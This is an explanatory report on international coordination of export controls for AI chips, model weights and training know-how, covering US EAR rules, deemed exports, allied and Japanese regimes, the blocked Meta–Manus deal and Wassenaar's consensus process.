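# International Coordination of Export Controls on AI Technology: Wassenaar, Agreements Among Allies and Extraterritorial Rules

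## What does it mean to control the export of AI technology?

Export controls are laws that require people and companies to get a government's permission before sending certain items abroad. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, away from rivals and hostile states. Much of artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use, since the same chip can train a translation system or a system for picking out targets.

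The best-known controls on AI apply to chips, but much of one AI developer's advantage over another is knowledge of how to design and train a model, and of which data to use and in what order. This knowledge can exist in several countries at once, so if only one of them forbids its export, a buyer can seek it in the others.

An imaginary AI laboratory has offices in San Francisco, London and Singapore. Its San Francisco researchers develop a new training method that needs only a third of the computing power to produce an equally capable model. The full method fits in a ten-page memo, which the company keeps secret. If the US government wanted to keep the memo out of China, its options would depend on specific legal categories.

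### Lists and licences

A control list is an official list of the goods, software and technology that need a licence, or government permission, for export. Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the recipient and the recipient's intended use.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The definitions in BIS's *Part 772* describe a Commerce Control List with ten subject categories, such as electronics (category 3) and computers (category 4). Each category has five groups, lettered A to E: equipment, testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which begins with its category and group. An entry whose ECCN starts with "4E" is therefore technology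 in the computer category.

An item can be subject to US export law without needing a licence. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, uses the phrase "subject to the EAR" for everything within the bureau's jurisdiction, including nearly every item on US soil and nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99. They can usually be exported without a licence, although BIS may require one because of the destination or recipient.

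Britain and Singapore have their own control lists and licensing offices. Complying with one country's rules does not excuse anyone from following another's, and BIS says so explicitly about foreign law. A laboratory with offices in three countries therefore has three sets of rules to follow.

### Goods, software and technology

The American regulations call goods "commodities", meaning any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. Software means programs fixed in some tangible medium. "Technology" is much narrower than in everyday speech and means the information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item, so a chip is a commodity but the drawings for making it are technology.

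Information can count as technology in any form. The definition in BIS's list of terms covers blueprints, formulae and computer files, as well as speech and whatever a visitor can learn by looking. An export with no shipment, such as an email, a download, a call or a conversation, is an intangible transfer, and customs officers have no package to inspect. The laboratory's method can fall into two of the legal classes at once, because the memo that explains it is technology and the code that carries it out is software.

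The main test for whether information needs a licence is in the General Technology Note, part of BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*. Under the note, the controls apply to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, so information does not need a licence merely because it is valuable or secret. "Required" covers only the portion of the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled level of performance.

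BIS uses an example to explain which technology counts as "required". Suppose the list controls a product if it runs at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer who knows techniques A, B and C can get the product only to 399 MHz, but one who also knows D and E can reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology and therefore controlled, even though nobody could make the controlled product without A, B and C.

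The test can cover early research, because "development" means every stage before serial production, including design research and design concepts. A rough idea on a whiteboard can therefore qualify if it leads to a listed product. Advanced chips are listed, and the training method in the memo runs on them. But a chip reaches its rated performance without the memo, so on a plain reading the memo is not "required" for the chip. The method helps to make a trained model, and unless the list includes that model, or some other item for which the method is peculiarly responsible, the General Technology Note does not control the memo. The memo is then most likely EAR99, which means it is within the bureau's jurisdiction but can ordinarily be sent to London or Singapore without a licence.

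A government could close this gap on its own territory by adding a control-list entry for training methods or for the models they produce. BIS has temporary codes, such as 0E521 for technology, for items it wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. It is less clear whether such an entry would do much good if other countries had no equivalent.

### Chips, model weights and AI know-how

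Exporting "AI technology" can mean exporting chips, model weights or know-how, and a control on one does not necessarily cover the others.

Chips are physical goods, so officials can count and inspect them. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would be diverted to someone else. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions, so the imaginary laboratory could probably still equip its Singapore office if its head office is in San Francisco. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms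 embargo. Controls on shipment alone had missed this kind of access, because a company that rents the use of a chip abroad never takes delivery of it.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the requirement for the five countries as covering "related software and technology" along with the hardware. The technology must relate to a listed item, so a document explaining how to manufacture a controlled chip could need a licence before it went to a Singaporean company. The memo on training would not need one, even though it might be worth far more to the same company.

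Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, given suitable hardware, without knowing how it was trained. They are stored as a computer file, which anyone with access can copy. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created a control on the weights of advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not release the weights to the public. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The E in the code means that BIS classed weights as technology, like blueprints, rather than as software.

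The entry never took effect in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, did not enforce it in the meantime, and formally withdrew the regulations in the November 2026 rule.

The control would have been hard to apply to the memo anyway. If a model used to take 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train and the new method cuts that to a third, or 0.8 × 10^26, an equally capable model now falls below the threshold. The General Technology Note covers information responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled level. A method that saves computing does something close to the reverse, since it lets a developer get the same result while staying below that level. It is debatable how a licensing officer would have resolved this, but a threshold in operations measures the computing used to train a model, and much of the most valuable AI research aims to reduce that computing.

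AI know-how consists of the training methods, model designs, data recipes and research insights used to produce a model's weights. Someone with this know-how and chips can train the next model and improve on it, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will become outdated. Know-how is also harder to define in a regulation than chips or weights. A chip has measurable performance and a weights file has a training history, but know-how has no agreed unit or clear boundary, and a research insight may be only a sentence long.

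Searching recent American documents for "AI" can mislead, because some now say "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead. President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The November chip rule accordingly refers to "advanced SI semiconductors", and the BIS (2026) press release announcing it refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", but these are the same chips as before. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

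### How the memo crosses a border

US law treats most of the ways the memo could leave San Francisco as exports. BIS says an export includes transmission out of the country "in any manner". A researcher who emails the memo to London has exported it, and so has an engineer who flies to Singapore with a copy on a laptop. If a colleague in London opens the file on a server in California, the contents have also left the country.

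Technology can also be exported through conversation. It is "released" when a foreign person learns it from a spoken or written exchange, or from looking at something that reveals it. This can happen on a video call with a company's Singapore office, or when visitors see a whiteboard. A release to a foreign national inside the United States, such as in a San Francisco office, is a deemed export and counts as an export to that person's country. If an engineer memorises a method and moves to Singapore without any documents, the release happens when the engineer explains the method to a foreign colleague.

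The London office might then forward the memo to Singapore. This is a re-export, a movement from one foreign country to another. BIS claims authority over the memo because it is of US origin, even though the sender and recipient are both outside the United States.

Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. But anyone who hands over a decryption key or password, knowing that it will expose the technology, needs the same authorisation as they would to hand over the technology itself.

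These definitions determine whether an export has happened, but not every export needs a licence. Sending an unlisted memo to London or Singapore ordinarily would not. If BIS listed the method, many routine practices at the laboratory would need a licence because they count as exports under the same definitions.

BIS does not regulate unclassified technology that is available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, whether through a library, an open conference or a public website. The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. If a company decides to keep its results proprietary, the exemption ends and the regulations can apply. A few exceptions, including certain encryption software and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, stay subject to the regulations even after someone posts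 them online.

Suppose researchers in the London office find the same method independently, without using American technology, and write a memo that has never been in the United States. British law decides whether that memo may go to Singapore or Beijing. An American control-list entry covering the San Francisco memo would not by itself apply to the London one. A rival laboratory in Paris or Seoul could be in the same position.

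### Three remedies

Governments have three main ways of dealing with the London memo. They can agree on a common list through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a body of 42 states that decides by consensus. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, it rests on no treaty, and each member applies the controls through its own laws. A smaller group of allies can also adopt matching controls without waiting for the rest, as Japan did in 2023 and the Netherlands in 2024 when they put advanced chipmaking equipment on their national lists after the United States had restricted it. Or the United States can extend its own law abroad, chiefly through the foreign direct product (FDP) rule, which places some foreign-made items under US export law because American technology, software or equipment was used to make them.

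A control is multilateral when all members of an international regime adopt it, plurilateral when a chosen group of states does, and unilateral when one state acts alone. The FDP rule is unilateral, however far it reaches. No group of states appears to have adopted a joint control on AI know-how, so the evidence on how well such a control might work comes largely from related controls on software, quantum computing and chipmaking machines, and from the short-lived American control on model weights.

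## How does AI know-how escape a control that only one country applies?

Suppose BIS adds the San Francisco laboratory's training method to the Commerce Control List, with a licence requirement for China, and no other country does the same. Emailing the ten-page memo to Beijing without a licence would then be illegal. A Chinese developer could still obtain the method if another laboratory discovers it independently, or if an employee who knows it takes a job elsewhere. The developer could also get it through a foreign office, a joint research project, someone who received it lawfully and passed it on, or the purchase or relocation of a company.

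### A copied idea and a diverted chip

When a smuggler diverts a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, Singapore has one chip fewer. The exporter has a serial number and shipping records, so an inspector who visits the data centre can find that the chip is missing. The buyer in Shanghai gets the computing power of one chip and has to smuggle another to double it.

When a researcher explains a training method to a rival, nothing goes missing from the laboratory, which may never notice the leak. The rival can then use the method for every model it trains and can easily pass it to others. Courts can punish the person who disclosed it, but they can't make the rival's engineers forget it. Partial enforcement therefore works less well for ideas than for chips. If customs officers stop half of all smuggled chips, they halve the smuggled computing power, but a government that stops nine out of ten leaks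 of a method may only delay its spread.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, examined how companies could prevent such leaks. Their term "algorithmic insights" means roughly the same as AI know-how here. They identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain such an insight, including through a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted thought that routes through people were highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. Stolen model weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

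The RAND team doesn't regard the problem as hopeless. They set out five levels of protection and think most leading developers may already take many of the measures in the lower ones. The top two levels could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. An export control might give a company a legal reason to adopt such measures, but a licensing office can't carry them out itself.

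### Who has the know-how

By one measure, almost all frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI decides which models are notable, using criteria such as performance and citations, so the list doesn't include every model.

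People who could understand and use a new method are more widely spread. Stanford HAI, whose data leave out China, reports about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and 50,500 in India. Among US allies, Germany had 48,500, Britain 34,400, Canada 31,500 and France 18,800, which together is about three-fifths of the US number. Singapore has only about 6,600, but that is one of the highest numbers per inhabitant in the world. These figures include anyone with a visible record of research, data or models, and most of them will never have seen a leading company's secret methods.

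China's own research capacity has grown quickly. Among researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the share working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The three main hubs at the 2025 conference were Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, according to AI World.

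An American control would cover the largest stock of frontier know-how, and probably most of what is secret. The second-largest stock is already in the country the control targets. Allied laboratories matter more for how many of their people could learn a method, improve it and take it elsewhere than for how many frontier models they build.

More of this knowledge is secret now than in the past. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 with open-source code, according to Stanford HAI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that leading companies publish fewer papers on their improvements. Export controls can cover more of the knowledge when it is secret, since the American rules largely exempt published research.

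### Independent discovery

When a London laboratory develops a method independently, British law governs its export, and a method that is not on the control list ordinarily needs no licence. The same is true in the European Union, where Regulation 2021/821 lists the dual-use items that need a licence to leave the bloc, and in Japan under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. All three systems also have "catch-all" powers over unlisted items, mainly where the exporter knows of a military use or a link to weapons of mass destruction, or the government has warned of one. A general method for training language models would not normally meet that test.

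Rediscovery can be quick because competitors learn from a new product that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other laboratories released their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners knew was possible once one had run it.

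Neither case required anyone to leak a secret. The developers of o1 could hardly have sold it without revealing that it existed. American software companies had a similar complaint in the 1990s, when foreign firms could sell encryption products that American firms could not freely export. How long a control on AI know-how preserves a head start depends partly on how much a rival can infer from using the product, which an export licence for the memo does not affect.

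### Staff who change employer or country

Senior AI researchers change employers often. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that within a month Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google for Anthropic. A fourth co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines had also left within a year. These moves were between American companies, and hiring someone is not in itself an export. But the moves suggest that even rich companies find it hard to keep their staff's knowledge to themselves.

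Contracts only partly prevent know-how from spreading. A non-disclosure agreement can forbid an engineer to hand over a memo or describe a particular secret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such agreements and trade secret law don't stop people from taking general methods and tacit expertise (skill they can't fully write down) with them when they move. It would be hard to stop this without preventing people from working in their own profession.

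Researchers move from the United States to China less often than the publicity suggests. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and worked at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The sample is small, and these researchers were chosen because they had published at a conference, so they may not have known any company's secrets. The count is also a poor measure of leakage, because one departure may be enough to transfer a method, however many researchers stay.

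### Deemed exports and their foreign equivalents

A government that wants to control this route must decide how to treat people who lawfully learn a method inside its borders and might later leave. The United States, Europe and Japan have made different choices. The table covers the case where each has put the method on its own control list and an engineer explains it to a colleague in person, without anything leaving the country.

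| Place | When the conversation needs a licence | Who can ordinarily listen without one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The listener is a foreign national, and sending the method to that person's country would need a licence | Citizens and permanent residents |
| European Union | Rarely: a narrow rule covers technical assistance to visitors for certain weapons and military uses | Almost anyone living in the EU, whatever their nationality |
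| United Kingdom | Rarely: mainly when the speaker knows, or the government has warned, that someone will use it abroad for weapons of mass destruction | Almost anyone in the country, whatever their nationality |
| Japan | The listener is a non-resident, or a resident under significant foreign influence | Other residents, whatever their nationality |

Under the American rule, BIS looks to the listener's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to a primer on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. The rule covers technology and source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* says that companies most often encounter the rule when they employ foreign nationals. The San Francisco laboratory would need a licence to teach the listed method to a Chinese citizen on a work visa, but not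 to one with a green card.

EU export controls depend mainly on whether the technology leaves the bloc. An email, a telephone call or a shared folder can count as an export if the recipient is outside the EU. If a Paris laboratory explains a listed method to a Chinese employee who lives in France, EU law generally requires no licence. If that employee later moves to Beijing and explains the method there from memory, EU law offers little control, because the employee no longer lives in the EU and no file has crossed its border.

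British export law has a similar gap. Britain partly fills it through immigration rules, under which many foreign nationals need clearance from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects. The scheme checks people before they start a course or post, but doesn't require a new decision each time a colleague explains something to them.

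Japan's control on technology transfers used to depend on residence. A transfer from a resident to a non-resident needed a licence, but a transfer between residents did not, and a foreign national ordinarily becomes a resident on taking a job in Japan or after six months there. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes the weakness that a person can receive the information in Japan and then move abroad. On 1 May 2022 Japan began to treat certain residents as non-residents for this purpose. Tokyo Metropolitan University's *About the Specific Category Approach* (2023) explains that the licence is now needed when such a resident learns the technology, rather than when that resident passes it to someone abroad.

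METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance* (2021), a handout from Japan's trade ministry, defines three groups of residents to whom this applies:

- People under a foreign government's, company's or university's control by contract, such as a professor in Japan who also has a post at a foreign university. Working for a foreign company's Japanese subsidiary doesn't count.
- People substantially under a foreign government's control through money, such as a student on a foreign government scholarship, or a researcher who receives large personal grants from a state recruitment programme.
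- People acting in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

The rule applies to Japanese citizens too, and METI stresses that a person in one of these groups isn't necessarily a security concern. The employer has to check whether staff belong to one, largely by asking new staff to sign a confirmation.

The American and Japanese tests can produce opposite results. A Chinese citizen who works for a Tokyo laboratory, with no other employer and no foreign government money, can learn the listed method in Tokyo without a licence but would need one in San Francisco on a work visa. An American professor with a second post at a Chinese university can learn it in San Francisco without a licence, but the same arrangement would trigger the Japanese rule in Tokyo.

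Japan's approach seems closer to the risk, since being paid from abroad is better evidence of a likely transfer than nationality is. It is harder to enforce, though, because an employer can check a visa but may never learn of a second salary. Neither rule does much to stop an engineer who joins with no foreign ties, learns the method lawfully and accepts an offer from Beijing two years later. Disclosing the method at that point may well be illegal, but the authorities would have to find out about a conversation in another country.

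### Foreign offices, joint research and onward transfer

American law still applies to the listed method after it reaches the London office. If a London engineer explains it to an Indian colleague there, the conversation may be a "deemed re-export" to India. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* uses that term for a release outside the United States to a national of a third country. BIS exempts some of these releases, such as those to certain regular employees, but the company still has to check. British law ordinarily would not restrict the conversation.

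Joint research involves people whom the laboratory doesn't employ. Under the EU regulation, a Paris partner could share most listed technology with colleagues in Munich or Warsaw without a licence, since only the most sensitive items need one for transfers between member states. The technology could then leave the EU through any of them. Japan requires permission to email regulated technology abroad or carry it out on a USB drive, according to the University of Tsukuba's *Definition of ”resident”or”non-resident*. If the partners plan to publish, the American exemption for fundamental research may also apply.

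One-country control looks weakest in practice against onward transfer. Suppose the London office received the memo lawfully and forwards it to a contractor in Singapore, who sends it to a customer in Shanghai. BIS would regard both steps as re-exports of American technology. But if neither Britain nor Singapore lists the method, nobody has broken either country's export law. The emails and witnesses that would prove the American offence are in London and Singapore. By then the London researchers may also have changed the method, which makes its American origin harder to establish.

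*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), surveyed which allies have the legal powers that the United States uses against China's AI and chip industries. It found that missing powers don't fully explain why allied controls differ from American ones, and that enforcement capacity and willingness to act also matter.

### When a whole company moves

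A buyer can also acquire the people, code and documents together. The main recent example involves a Chinese control and an American buyer. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China in 2022 and moved to Singapore in July 2025. According to Caixin Global (2026), Meta acquired it that December for $2 billion, in a deal structured partly to hire its staff.

China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would review the deal under rules on foreign investment, technology transfer and export control. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that the authorities called the two founders to Beijing in March and barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April, China's state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to unwind it. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's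 AI sector under the country's investment security rules. The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, which suggests the authorities cared about where the business had come from, not where it was registered.

Singapore did not object to China blocking Meta's deal with Manus. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports a minister's view that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may relocate. By August, Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

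A single government thus reversed a completed sale in another country. It probably helped that both founders were in Beijing and that Singapore was content to let China decide. The fate of the know-how is less clear. Former Manus employees had worked at Meta's Singapore site for months, and Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems only at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The companies could separate their databases and return the shares, but engineers on both sides would still know whatever they had learned from each other before then.

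The United States, Britain, Japan and EU members would deal with a foreign takeover mainly through investment screening, because a sale of shares is not in itself an export of technology. The US Committee on Foreign Investment can review a foreign takeover of any American business. Advance notice is mandatory for some deals, depending partly on whether the company's technology would need an export licence, so filing could be voluntary if the technology is a training method that is not on the control list. Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires notification of many acquisitions in defined areas of AI. Japan requires prior notice of foreign investment in designated sectors, and in the EU, member states decide whether to block a purchase.

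A founder who emigrates is harder to stop. These governments can require licenses for sharing files and, in some cases, for conversations, but they ordinarily can't keep someone in the country because they know how to train a model.

### How fast methods spread

The best available figures measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

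Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are close behind as well. Epoch AI puts their average lag at four months since January 2026. Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, puts the historical range at six to eighteen months.

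None of these directly measures how quickly a method spreads. A Chinese company may catch up by doing its own research, hiring, or training on the outputs of an American model, and its lag also reflects a shortage of chips. A rival could also learn a method within weeks but need months to train a model with it.

One rough estimate of how quickly inside information gets out comes from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which suggests that access to one company's private information is about as useful as knowing what outsiders will know, rumours included, two and a half months later. The essay focuses on information relevant to AI risk, and the figure is one person's guess, though it is similar to the median answer from company staff the author asked. The essay also reports that the author heard good gossip about one AI company from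 friends at another.

### Why a leaky control might still buy time

Even a complete copy of the memo may not be enough to use the method well. Engineers also need to know which settings fail, what a healthy training run looks like and how to fix an unhealthy one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some innovations may stay within a company because they depend on its particular combination of models, hardware and software. This makes a stolen document less valuable and an experienced employee more so, which means that a control that stops emails but not job offers would miss much of the know-how.

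Whoever receives the know-how also needs chips. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for even a tenfold shortage of computing. It points out that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Those two companies still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what others have found. By contrast, Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger.

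Suppose the San Francisco laboratory has ten units of computing and a Chinese rival has one. The imaginary method cuts the computing needed by two-thirds, so each unit does the work of three. The laboratory's effective lead is thirty to one while it alone has the method, and returns to ten to one once the rival has it too. Secrecy therefore triples the lead, which is substantial, but the rival remains far behind after the leak because it has fewer chips.

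Some methods would favour the leader even after everyone had them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites research finding that many algorithmic improvements bring larger gains at larger scales, so a company with little computing power gains less from the same method. Developing new methods also takes computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting it may therefore slow research, although some innovations need very few operations to develop. Controls on chips may therefore achieve part of what a control on know-how would be meant to achieve.

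Methods also lose their value as the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that never obtained the San Francisco method could expect to reach the same threefold saving through ordinary progress in about thirteen months, although San Francisco would have moved on by then. If the method would have leaked after three months and a control delays the leak until month six, the control prolongs the lead by three months, but the lead would have lasted about a year at most even if the method had never leaked.

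Those three months could be useful if a government or developer used them to, for example, fix a security flaw before a rival can build an equally dangerous model. But the licensing rules that create the delay also apply to many of the people who create the lead. In the sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors, 27% of researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 31% in the United States, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89% since 2017. If a deemed-export rule kept foreign researchers away from the most interesting work, some would probably leave or never come, and those who left would take what they knew with them.

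## How does Wassenaar decide, and what has Russia blocked?

A common control list would close some of the gaps around the San Francisco memo. If Britain and Singapore both listed the training method, forwarding the memo without a licence would break local law as well as American law. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and nearly all of the EU. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, written in late 2024, its influence extends further because Singapore, Taiwan and Israel have similar controls without being members. But the Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block its decisions.

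### From COCOM to Wassenaar

Wassenaar replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States and six allies set up in 1950 to keep strategic technology away from communist countries. COCOM eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

*Revising Export Control Lists*, a study from around 2013, describes COCOM as an extra layer on top of national export laws. If France wanted to sell a listed computer to China, French officials first needed COCOM's approval. Licensing experts, mostly from the members' Paris embassies, met weekly to consider such requests, and one member could block another's sale. COCOM never published its lists. Its secretariat of about 30 people worked in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to NTI, and the Americans had a lot of influence over its decisions.

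Even these allies disagreed about what to control. When relations with Moscow were at their worst, the United States wanted to restrict anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, on the theory that military power depends on economic power. European members generally preferred to restrict only technology that contributed directly and significantly to military power, partly because they had more trade with the East to lose.

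The collapse of the Soviet bloc removed most of COCOM's purpose, and its members closed it on 31 March 1994. They designed its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, with several countries that COCOM had been created to contain, including Russia, Poland and Hungary. The arrangement's 33 original members adopted its founding document, the Initial Elements, in July 1996.

The Initial Elements name no adversary. They aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and dual-use technology, meaning build-ups that could upset the security of a region. The Wassenaar Arrangement describes itself as "not directed against any state or group of states". Members apply its controls at their own discretion, so today the French government decides whether a listed computer can be sold from France to China.

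Wassenaar members report to each other instead of asking permission. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says members report refused licences for ordinary dual-use items twice a year. For a more sensitive group of items, they report refusals within 30 to 60 days and completed transfers twice a year.

Listing an item therefore doesn't determine who may buy it. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which makes the most advanced chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export it. The United States could have blocked the sale itself under COCOM, but it had no vote under Wassenaar and reportedly lobbied the Dutch government to refuse the licence (South China Morning Post, 2026).

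*Revising Export Control Lists* found that Russia and Ukraine treated the dual-use list as a reference list rather than a control list.

### How a proposal becomes law

Only governments can propose changes, although companies often suggest them. If Britain wanted every member to control the training method, its officials would fill in a form with thirteen sections, including the proposed wording and a technical justification, and upload it to a secure system in early March.

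The other members would judge the proposal against agreed criteria. The item should be important to developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities, and no other export control regime should already cover it. Members should also be able to control it in practice and specify it clearly and objectively, preferably with measurements that industry already uses. The drafting guidelines advise against entries that depend on what the buyer plans to do with the item. This advice is awkward to apply to a general training method, because its danger depends largely on what the buyer trains with it.

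Members also ask whether countries outside the Arrangement can supply the item. China is not a member, so Britain would have a weak case for listing a method if Chinese laboratories already had an equivalent.

The proposal would then go to the Experts Group, where government specialists negotiate the text. *Revising Export Control Lists* puts the usual number of proposals at about 60 a year, and the Wassenaar Arrangement counted some 288 papers in its 2019 review. The United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more delegates, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent any. Companies can take part only as members of a national delegation.

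At the end of the first two-week session, the Experts Group polls each state on each proposal. Smaller technical groups and pairs of governments work on the wording over the summer, and the Experts Group meets again in September. If every state can accept the text, it goes to the annual plenary in December. If not, members drop it or return to it the next year. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under discussion for only three years before its sponsor has to withdraw and rewrite it.

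The plenary lasts about two days, and many of the officials there have not worked on the proposals. The experts therefore try to resolve political objections before December. Wassenaar has no majority vote, so a proposal fails if any of the 42 states refuses to accept it.

Approval at the plenary does not by itself change any country's law. Some countries use the Wassenaar lists directly and can apply a change at once, but others need almost a year. Expertise France, a French government agency, points out that in Europe the text has to be translated into 24 languages. The United States added the December 2022 decisions to its regulations on 18 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

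On that schedule, a proposal that a government submits in March and the plenary approves the same year becomes American law about nineteen months later. One that needs all three years takes about three and a half. RAND's figures suggest that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halved every eight months until 2023. If that trend continued, the computing needed would fall to less than a fifth of its original level in the first case and to about a fortieth in the second, so a threshold that British officials chose in March could be badly out of date before anyone had to obey it.

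Officials had a similar problem with computers in the 1980s, when COCOM's members repeatedly changed their definition of a controlled computer because new designs fell outside the old one. They eventually invented a measure called "composite theoretical performance", which no company used, so manufacturers had to make special measurements to learn whether their products needed a licence. Wassenaar inherited the measure. In the 1990s a proposed change took around two years to become national law, and computer performance was likely to double in that time, so negotiators had to guess how high to set the limit. Then it became possible to link many ordinary computers into a powerful one, and a limit on single machines lost most of its effect.

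Wassenaar's members already accept that an email can be an export, so Britain would not have to persuade them. In 2001 they agreed that transferring controlled technology carries risks whatever the medium, and in 2006 they adopted two pages of best practices on controlling intangible transfers. These apply only to technology already on the list.

### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Wassenaar's working papers are confidential, so most of what outsiders know about a failed proposal comes from officials of the states that supported it.

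The best-documented case is quantum technology. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, a 2023 review from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Brockmann and Héau write that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. Their source is a public talk by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS. As an American official, Estevez was not a neutral source, but he was in a position to know.

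There is less evidence that Russia blocked controls on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands said in 2023 that it would propose controls on equipment for making advanced semiconductors, along with the related software and technology. The Dutch trade minister thought that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal, but this prediction doesn't show that Russia did so.

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure of several additions in 2025 to "a Russian veto", but its summary doesn't name the items. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* says that Russia has used its veto to block updates since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and refers readers to a 2024 European Commission white paper. Taken literally, the firm's claim is too broad, because members have updated the lists every year since the invasion.

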